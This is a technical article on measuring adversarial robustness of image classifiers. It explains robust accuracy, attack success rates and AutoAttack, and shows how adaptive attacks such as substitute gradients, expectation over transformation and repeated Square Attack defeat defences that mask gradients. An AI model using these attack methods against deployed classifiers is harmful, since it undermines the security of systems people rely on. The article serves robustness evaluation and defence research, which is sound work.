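# Overall and Per-Class Robustness Metrics for Machine Learning Models Under Adversarial Attack

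## What an attack test records and the basic rates computed from it

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. To measure it, evaluators take test inputs with known answers, attack each one by altering it within agreed limits, and count how often the model answers incorrectly. From the same record of attempts, they compute an overall metric for the whole test set and a per-class metric for each category, since a model that is robust on average may still be easy to fool on some categories, such as cats or stop signs.

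### Adversarial examples and threat models

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (such as cat, ship and truck) with a test set of 10,000 images. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier mislabels it. Sometimes the change is physical. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, and others who misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. More often, an algorithm edits the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice.

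An attack test limits how the attacker may change an input, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would not test the classifier's robustness. Evaluators write these limits down in a *threat model*. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019), a threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In some applications only one kind of error matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and defences, while a black-box attacker may be able to do little more than send inputs and read the answers.

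Capability, for images, usually means a cap on how far the altered image may lie from the original. This cap is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, and it needs a definition of distance. Two are standard:

- The **ℓ∞ distance** is the largest change to any single value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the attacker may move all of them at once, but none by more than 8 steps. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.
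- The **ℓ2 distance** is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the square root. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set these budgets for its public CIFAR-10 leaderboards, on the grounds that changes this small should leave the true label intact. The budgets are far from equivalent, since moving every value by the full 8 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A value of ε therefore has no clear meaning unless the distance is also given.

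### The record of a test

The raw result of an attack test is a table with one row per input. The columns hold the true class, the model's prediction on the clean (unaltered) input, and its prediction under each combination of attack and budget. Comparing two labels shows whether an attack on a classifier worked, but tests of language models need a judge to decide this, and usually a rule for handling repeated attempts.

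The heading of each attack column should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) offers an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 (roughly 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. Nobody could check the claim if any of these details were missing.

Here is an invented record for ten images and two untargeted attacks, A and B, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bold marks the predictions that an attack turned from right to wrong.

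| Input | True class | Clean prediction | Under attack A | Under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | **dog** | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | **truck** | **truck** |
| 4 | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | **cat** | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | **cat** |
| 7 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 8 | ship | ship | ship | **truck** |
| 9 | ship | ship | ship | ship |
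| 10 | ship | ship | ship | ship |

The model classifies nine of the ten clean inputs correctly and misclassifies input 4. Attack A makes the model misclassify inputs 1, 3 and 5, and attack B makes it misclassify inputs 3, 6 and 8. Input 3 is the only one on which both attacks succeed.

Four basic rates follow from three counts. Let N be the number of inputs, K the number the model gets right when clean, and R the number it gets right both when clean and under the attack. Here N = 10, K = 9, and R = 6 for each of the two attacks.

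| Rate | Formula | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | K / N | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Robust accuracy | R / N | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Misclassification rate under attack | (N − R) / N | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Attack success rate (ASR), initially correct inputs | (K − R) / K | 3/9 | 3/9 |

Input 4 counts against robust accuracy even though neither attack had any effect on it, because the model already gets the original image wrong. Croce and colleagues define an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget, including no change at all. Dong and colleagues instead define accuracy under attack using only the attacked image, so if an attack happened to change the model's prediction for input 4 from "dog" to "cat", their formula would count it as a success for the model. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input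 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoid this problem by attacking only the images that the model first gets right and counting all the others as failures.

They also point out an identity that links three of the rates:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

In the example, 9/10 × 6/9 = 6/10. The identity holds only when ASR refers to initially correct inputs and both figures come from the same attack on the same images, so it can be used to check published tables. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 84.22% clean accuracy, 49.43% robust accuracy and an ASR of 41.31%, which matches 1 − 49.43/84.22. For one of the paper's ImageNet models, the clean accuracy of 24.77% and robust accuracy of 12.76% imply an ASR of about 48.5%, but the table lists 77.73%. Either the robust accuracy and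 ASR differ in the attack, the images or the way of counting, or one of them is an error. A reader should find out which before using either figure.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. On average, they classify 87.49% of images correctly when clean and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model classifies 93.6% correctly when clean and 75.28% under attack, so by the identity its ASR is about 20%.

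*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, prefers ASR to robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends on both the model's original accuracy and its resistance to attack. That is a fair reason when evaluating an attack, but when evaluating a model, ASR alone can make a poor model look good. Jung and Szyller also tested a model trained so that its robustness is easier to prove. Its ASR was only 14.80%, far better than the 41.31% above, but its clean accuracy was 35.94%, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed that. Reporting clean accuracy alongside either rate removes the ambiguity.

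### How the success rate depends on its definition

Attack success rate is the least standardised of the four. The formula above excludes inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that combine sound, video and text, does the same so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) instead divides all inputs misclassified after the attack by all inputs tested. On the ten-image record that gives 4/10, which includes input 4 even though the model got it wrong before the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all inputs, but its numerator counts "perturbed samples", which it describes as successfully perturbed images. Under a strict reading, that excludes input 4 and gives 3/10.

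So one column of one record yields 30%, 33% or 40%. The spread is wider for real models because they make more clean errors. For the CIFAR-10 model with 84.22% clean and 49.43% robust accuracy, the attack causes new errors on 34.8% of all images and 41.3% of the initially correct ones, and 50.6% of all images end up wrong. Someone could publish any of the three as "the attack success rate", so identical results could appear up to 16 points apart in two papers.

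The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants the answer "truck", the targeted rates over all ten inputs are 1/10 for attack A and 2/10 for attack B, because their columns contain one truck and two trucks, although their untargeted rates are identical. Neither attack was run with "truck" as its target, so estimating what a targeted attack could achieve requires a separate run. With equally strong attacks and the same denominator, a targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted one, because the chosen wrong answer also counts as an error. The difference may be small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular class takes only modestly larger changes than forcing any error, and that this gap shrinks as image resolution rises.

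The denominator often changes with the attacker's goal. Within the same paper, Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of initially correct images, but targeted successes by the number of all images. This matters for input 4, a cat that the model already calls a dog. If "dog" is the attacker's chosen class, the targeted rate counts this image as a success even before the attacker changes it. It helps to at least name the two rates separately, as *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) does with T-ASR and U-ASR.

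Papers also use different names for the same rate and the same name for different rates. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, notes that researchers have called the same quantity the fooling rate, the attack success rate and the error rate. In AURORA, a tool for testing classifiers of tabular data (rows of a spreadsheet or database), "misclassification rate" means the share of predictions that change under attack, and "attack success rate" is used only for targeted attacks (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*). This misclassification rate is practical because it needs no true labels, but it would count a change on input 4 from "dog" to the correct "cat" as a misclassification.

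This stems from a disagreement about what an adversarial example is. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the model to classify the original input correctly, while others require only that the prediction changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the two definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and small changes to the input. The definitions differ more as clean accuracy falls, and robust models tend to have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

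### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Inputs 6 and 8 survive attack A, but attack B succeeds on both within the same budget. An evaluator who ran only A would have listed them as robust. A failed attack shows only that one particular search, with its settings, found no altered image that the model gets wrong, whereas a successful attack produces such an image, which anyone can feed to the model to confirm the error.

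Measured robust accuracy is therefore an *upper bound* on the true value for the inputs tested, and measured ASR is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. In the example, A and B each show that true robust accuracy is at most 6/10, and combining the two columns tightens the bound. Computing the exact value would mean checking every permitted change to every input. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual distances this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

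The bound can be loose. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports robust accuracies more than 22 points apart for two attacks on the same classifier of handwritten digits. Mistakes in running an attack also inflate the measured robust accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how they were applied. NIST describes a history of defences that performed well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

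A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. A *certificate* for an input is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound because no attack within the budget can change the prediction on a certified input. Some certificates hold only with high probability, including those in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), whose method classifies many noisy copies of the input. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, whereas one more adversarial example barely affects a claim of 60% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures on 40% of inputs.

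In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The model correctly classifies 68.39% of the images under a strong set of attacks, and a verification program proves 65.08% of the images safe. The true robust accuracy on those images lies between these figures. The gap of 3.3 percentage points consists of images that the attacks failed to get misclassified but the program could not prove safe.

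The bounds are rarely so close. The same researchers trained that model with the help of a second one, the "teacher", which has a higher accuracy under attack, 72.41%. The teacher's certified accuracy is close to zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. A missing certificate does not prove that an attack can succeed, so the teacher may well be the more robust of the two. The measurements establish only that its true robust accuracy is between roughly 0 and 72.41%.

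## Choosing attacks and combining their results

In the ten-image record, the model has a robust accuracy of 6/10 under each of attacks A and B, but the attacks succeed on different images. An evaluator who has run both must combine the two columns of results into one figure.

### Mean over attacks and per-input worst case

The *mean over attacks* is the average of the two robust accuracies, which is again 6/10. The *per-input worst case* is the fraction of images that the model classifies correctly both when clean and under every attack in the set. Only images 2, 7, 9 and 10 meet this condition, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 4/10.

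Only the worst case describes an attacker who can choose which attack to use on each image. If A fails on image 6, the attacker can try B. The mean describes a much less plausible attacker, who picks A or B with equal probability for each image and submits the result without checking that it worked.

A weak attack also affects the two figures differently. Suppose the evaluator adds an attack C that never changes a prediction, so robust accuracy under C is 9/10. The mean rises to 7/10, although the model has not changed. The worst case stays at 4/10, and no further attack can raise it, because an image counts as an error once any attack succeeds on it. A developer could therefore improve a mean by adding useless attacks to the test. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the known faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

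A mean is reasonable when no adversary chooses the perturbation. For example, RobustBench's leaderboards for common corruptions, which imitate changes that happen to images naturally, average over the types and severities of corruption.

Computing the worst case requires each attack's result on each image. If two papers each published only "6/10" for this model, a reader could not tell whether the attacks broke the same three images or six different ones, so the combined figure could be anything from 3/10 to 6/10.

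### AutoAttack and what each of its components catches

Image classifiers are usually tested with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier ones, and reports the worst case for each image. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

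Three of the four use gradients. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and picks the class with the highest. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the most popular attack before AutoAttack, works as follows:

1. Compute a *loss*, a number that grows as the model gets closer to a wrong answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
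3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeat.

Croce and Hein identify a badly chosen step size and the choice of loss as two common reasons why PGD fails. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

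**APGD with cross-entropy loss.** Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Most attackers try this loss first, but it fails when that probability is very close to 1, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this without improving the model, since multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no prediction but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero, and PGD worked much better after they divided the model's logits by a constant.

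**Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.** This attack covers that blind spot. In its untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. A positive loss means the model has made an error. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn (on CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes). The target only guides the search, and any wrong answer counts as a success. Targeting makes the attack much stronger on some models. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version.

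**Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas APGD searches for the worst error within the budget. The image counts as broken if the change FAB finds fits the budget. FAB also uses gradients, but Croce and Hein note that it can work on some models where other gradient attacks fail.

**Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes to an image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a misclassification. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can work even when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker. It is weaker than the other three attacks on most CIFAR-10 models, but it was the strongest of the four on most models that classify handwritten digits.

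Here are results from Croce and Hein for four CIFAR-10 defences, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The column of means was calculated from their figures. *Adversarial training* means training the model on adversarial examples.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.72% | 44.04% |
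| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 47.03% | 29.35% |
| Controlling neural level sets (2019) | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 52.39% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.01% | 18.50% |

Bilateral adversarial training is slightly better than ordinary adversarial training when results are averaged across attacks, but almost 15 points worse in the worst case. The level-sets model has vanishing gradients, and an evaluator who used only cross-entropy loss would have reported a robust accuracy of nearly 80% instead of 40%. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB breaks no images, and Square Attack does better than every gradient attack.

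Even when the component attacks reduce accuracy to similar levels, they cause errors on partly different images. On the bilateral model, the strongest single attack reduces accuracy to 31.19%, and all four combined reduce it to 29.35%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. There is some evidence that AutoAttack can come close to the true robust accuracy. One of the handwritten-digit models had 93.96% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so the attacks can have missed at most 0.64% of the images. However, that model was trained to make such proofs possible, and the result may not carry over to models without such proofs.

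Taking shortcuts in the attacks weakens the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to reduce computing time, which gave accuracies about 0.5 points above the RobustBench figures for the same models. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because every model was tested the same way. But half a point can change a model's place on a leaderboard, so the paper's figures are not comparable with results from the full test.

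More steps do not always make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so running 1,000 steps is little evidence of a strong attack. It is more informative to plot robust accuracy against the number of steps and restarts, and to stop only when the curve is flat.

### How close an attack comes to the best known result

AutoAttack combines attacks that its designers judged to be complementary. To measure attack strength directly, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, some from public libraries and some from the original authors. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps.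 Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks need far more computation per step than others.

For each image, AttackBench records the smallest adversarial change that the attack found. From these distances it draws a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measures the area under it. A stronger attack needs smaller changes, so its curve falls sooner and the area is smaller. The benchmark then builds an ideal competitor by taking, for each image, the smallest change found by any attack in the pool. The attack's *optimality* on that model is

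optimality = (c × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c × ε₀ − area for the ideal competitor)

where c is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal competitor has broken every image. The product c × ε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded, so optimality runs from 0 for a useless attack to 1 for one that matches the ideal on every image.

If a model classifies two clean images correctly, then c = 1. Suppose the ideal competitor causes misclassification at distances of 2 and 6, so ε₀ = 6, and the attack under test does so at 3 and 6. The ideal competitor's area is 2 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 4, and the attack's is 3 × 1 + 3 × ½ = 4.5. The attack's optimality is therefore (6 − 4.5) / (6 − 4) = 0.75. Its *global optimality* is the average of its optimality over several models.

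Targeted APGD ranked first among ℓ∞ attacks on both datasets, with global optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several together.

The same attack can score very differently in different implementations. For ℓ1 attacks (where the distance is the sum of all the changes) on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in one popular library scored about 26%. That version made five random starts by default instead of one and used up its passes before it could search smaller budgets. A report should therefore give the library, its version and any settings that affect the search, as well as the attack's name.

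Optimality is relative to the pool. If every attack misses the same adversarial example, the ideal competitor misses it too.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this metric to build sets of attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries (forward and backward passes) where they add the most optimality per query. They chose the sets on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using RobustBench's usual perturbation budgets for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and comparable standard budgets for ℓ1. With 12,000 queries per image, the new sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models for ℓ2, lowering robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. They did at least as well on 10 models for ℓ1 but only 5 for ℓ∞, where AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

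In six years, researchers have found little that AutoAttack misses in the most studied case, ℓ∞ attacks on ordinary deterministic models. Its ℓ2 figures deserve more caution. For one ImageNet model with an ℓ2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set of attacks.

Scionis and colleagues also describe a way to save computing time. Extra queries can only lower a model's measured robustness, so if a new model already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one did after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it without finishing the test. This rule is safe for ranking models by that test, but it does not prove that the new model is truly less robust, because a different attack might lower the established model's measured robustness further.

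Their sets contain only white-box gradient attacks, and they warn that the results are unreliable for models that hide or distort gradients, so those models need a different approach.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Someone designing an *adaptive attack* first studies how the particular defence works. If a component makes standard attacks fail, they design the attack to bypass it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises Carlini and colleagues' advice as using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks, and checking that each has converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it is not adaptive because it treats every model the same way.

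The RobustBench leaderboard shows how much this can matter. Beside the AutoAttack result it has a column for the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found. For most models the two are identical or differ by a few hundredths of a point. In the April 2026 version of the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ 8/255, these four show larger gaps:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the model it builds on | What lowered the figure |
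|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger gain | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse, second model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | AutoAttack plus examples made on the original model |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – | 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained model that removes small variations in its internal values. This raises the leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would rank the modified model first. An adaptive attack lowered that accuracy to 73.10%, which puts the modified model second, behind the original. The attack used *backward pass differentiable approximation*, which runs the real model forwards but replaces the added operation with a similar, smooth one when computing the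 gradient. The MeanSparse model is also the top model in *VanillaBench*'s figures, and the best known result puts its attack success rate at about 22% rather than 20%.

The neural ODE defence adds a block that lets the model's internal values settle towards stable points. Its attackers made adversarial examples on the original model without this block, whose gradients were easier to use, and then fed them to the defended model. Combining these examples with AutoAttack lowered the defence's rank from fifth to sixteenth.

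k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which values survive, so the gradient jumps about and gives little guidance. The original paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack does not need gradients, and Croce and colleagues simply ran it 30 times from different random starts.

Three of the four defences build on an existing robust model, and each has a lower best known accuracy than the model it builds on. There is therefore no longer evidence that the additions helped. They may not have made the models weaker, though, because all of these figures are upper bounds and the original models' accuracy might also fall under equally strong attacks.

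RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input, because they are too hard to test in a standard way. According to Croce and colleagues, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

### Signs of gradient masking

In several of these cases, gradient-based attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed. This is called *gradient masking*, and it can be unintentional. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several warning signs, and the evaluations above show others.

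| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack breaks images that white-box attacks miss | The white-box attacker has more information and should do better | Run Square Attack with more queries and restarts; try adversarial examples made on a similar model |
| Most gradient values are zero | The attack has no direction to follow | Count the zeros; rescale the logits; use the DLR loss |
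| Different losses give very different results | At least one search is failing | Compare cross-entropy, DLR and targeted attacks image by image |
| One large step works better than many small ones | Small steps should be able to reach at least as good a result | Try a wide range of step sizes |
| Random changes within the budget find errors that the attack misses | A guided search should beat guessing | Test many random changes per image |
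| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | Every smaller change is still allowed | Repeat the attack at several budgets |
| An unlimited budget does not give 100% success | The attacker could replace the image completely | Raise the budget until every attack should succeed |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering robust accuracy | The search has not finished | Continue until the figure levels off |

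A warning sign can also result from a fault in the attack. In AttackBench, one library's version of an attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images, even with an unlimited ℓ∞ budget. The benchmark included undefended and ordinary robust models, so masking by the models is very unlikely to explain the low rate.

RobustBench automates the first check in the table. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The leaderboard marks the results for k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE defence as potentially unreliable, but it does not mark either MeanSparse model. Passing the checks therefore shows that the common failures are absent, but it is weak evidence of robustness because a new defence may fail in a way nobody has seen before. An evaluator should still ask which component is supposed to provide the robustness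 and try at least one attack that bypasses it.

### Defences with random components

Some defences add random noise or make random choices, so the same image can receive different answers on different runs. The gradient also changes between runs, which makes it a less reliable guide for the attack. Because the attack's outcome depends partly on chance, "broken" needs a definition.

The usual remedy for noisy gradients is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which computes the gradient several times and follows the average. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they tested randomised defences. The robust accuracy of one defence fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3% in their tests.

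Black-box attackers can also average if they can make enough queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) combined Square Attack with EOT, using up to ten queries per step in its main test. The attack reached a success rate of almost 80% against one older randomised defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the model's scores by a random factor, resisted the attack better. Widening the range of factors strengthened the defence, because the attacker then needed more queries to estimate the true scores. Since this kind of protection depends at least partly on how many queries the attacker can make, reports of robust accuracy for such a defence should include that number.

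*Purification* defences such as DiffPure have been the hardest to evaluate. They add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, hoping to remove the adversarial change too. Computing a gradient through the many steps of this process needs a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, averaged them with EOT, and found DiffPure and a similar defence less robust than their developers had claimed. It also found that AutoAttack's version for randomised models is sometimes weaker on these defences than the standard version. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

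*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) used the same random numbers in its attack and its final test, so the attacker could work against exactly the model that would later classify the image. Robust accuracy was 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet. The paper attributes the rest of the apparent robustness to masking by randomness. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers in advance, so these figures are pessimistic estimates of a deployed system's robustness. They are useful for showing how much protection purification gives when the attacker does not have to guess those numbers.

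Poor handling of randomness can also make a defence look too weak. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that testing each adversarial example with a single random draw gives unstable results. It proposes saving the examples and testing each one many times. Retesting examples from an earlier attack this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported. One likely reason is that an attack that stops at the first wrong answer also counts errors that happened by chance.

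When a model's output varies between runs, the number of tries the attacker gets is part of the threat model. Suppose a defended model classifies an altered image correctly on 90% of runs. An attacker with one try succeeds 10% of the time. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which one is being reported if the report omits both the number of tries and the rule for combining their results.

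### Several types of attack

The attacks in a set have so far all worked under the same limits, but a real attacker may not keep to one definition of distance, and a model can be robust under one and fragile under another. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same models under three distances. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, had a robust accuracy of 66.5% for ℓ∞, 64.2% for ℓ2 and 9.1% for ℓ1. Another, trained against ℓ1 changes, had 35.5%, 62.2% and 52.0% in the same order. The two models have similar means, 46.6% and 49.9%, but an attacker who can use any of the three distances leaves at most 9.1% of images correctly classified by the first model and at most 35.5% by the second. The true worst-case figures may be lower, because attacks under different distances may succeed on different images.

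The largest gap between average and worst case comes from *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including colour changes, small shifts of pixels and distortions that bend the image. Each type had 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the benchmark divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a small model trained against the same attack, then multiplies by 100 to get the *competitiveness ratio*. A model with 40% accuracy where the small model has 50% scores 80.

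The best average score was 67.76. A different model had the best worst-case score, 3.30, which was its lowest ratio over the 180 attacks. These scores are ratios to a reference accuracy. Because the reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

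Dai and colleagues pick one attack for the whole test set. This is still milder than the per-input worst case, because an attacker who could pick a different attack for each image would do at least as well. The result also depends heavily on which attack strengths the test includes, so ε has to be chosen fairly across very different kinds of change.

Dai and colleagues allow for an average weighted by how often each attack occurs, when those frequencies are known. When they are unknown, relying on an average can lead a developer to keep training a model that is becoming easier to break. Dai and colleagues found that with more of one kind of robust training, the average ratio generally rose while the worst-case ratio fell, mainly because of the attack that bends the image.

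## Choosing the perturbation budget and reporting across budgets

Most of the CIFAR-10 results above use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 models at this budget. For MNIST, which contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, they used 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They say the permitted changes should capture how similar two images look, but they don't derive either number.

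Later work largely reused these figures. Croce and colleagues took RobustBench's budgets from the existing literature, including the smaller 4/255 for ImageNet, and *SORA* (2026) still explains its use of 8/255 on most datasets as "similar to all previous works". Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the usual budgets. Of 22 robustness papers they examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

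A shared budget does make papers comparable. Whether it suits a particular task is a separate question.

### What could justify a budget

If the test is about security, the obvious limit on the perturbation is what the attacker can do. Someone who uploads an image to a website can change every pixel by any amount and may not care whether the result looks odd. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025) surveys current research and concludes that requiring imperceptible changes is not enough to describe real-world threats. A small ε makes sense for security only if something, such as a human reviewer, stops the attacker from making larger changes.

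If a person checks the inputs, the budget could be the largest change that person would miss. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people detected most altered images from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% of them at 8/255. By that standard the usual budget is too large, although the participants were looking for alterations and a busy operator may not be. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the limit of visibility higher, at 16/255.

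*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attack at a budget of 8/255 with ordinary image edits. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that is 0 for identical images, the attack scored 0.067 on average. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074. The paper calls the change small but does not claim it is invisible. That description seems about right for this budget.

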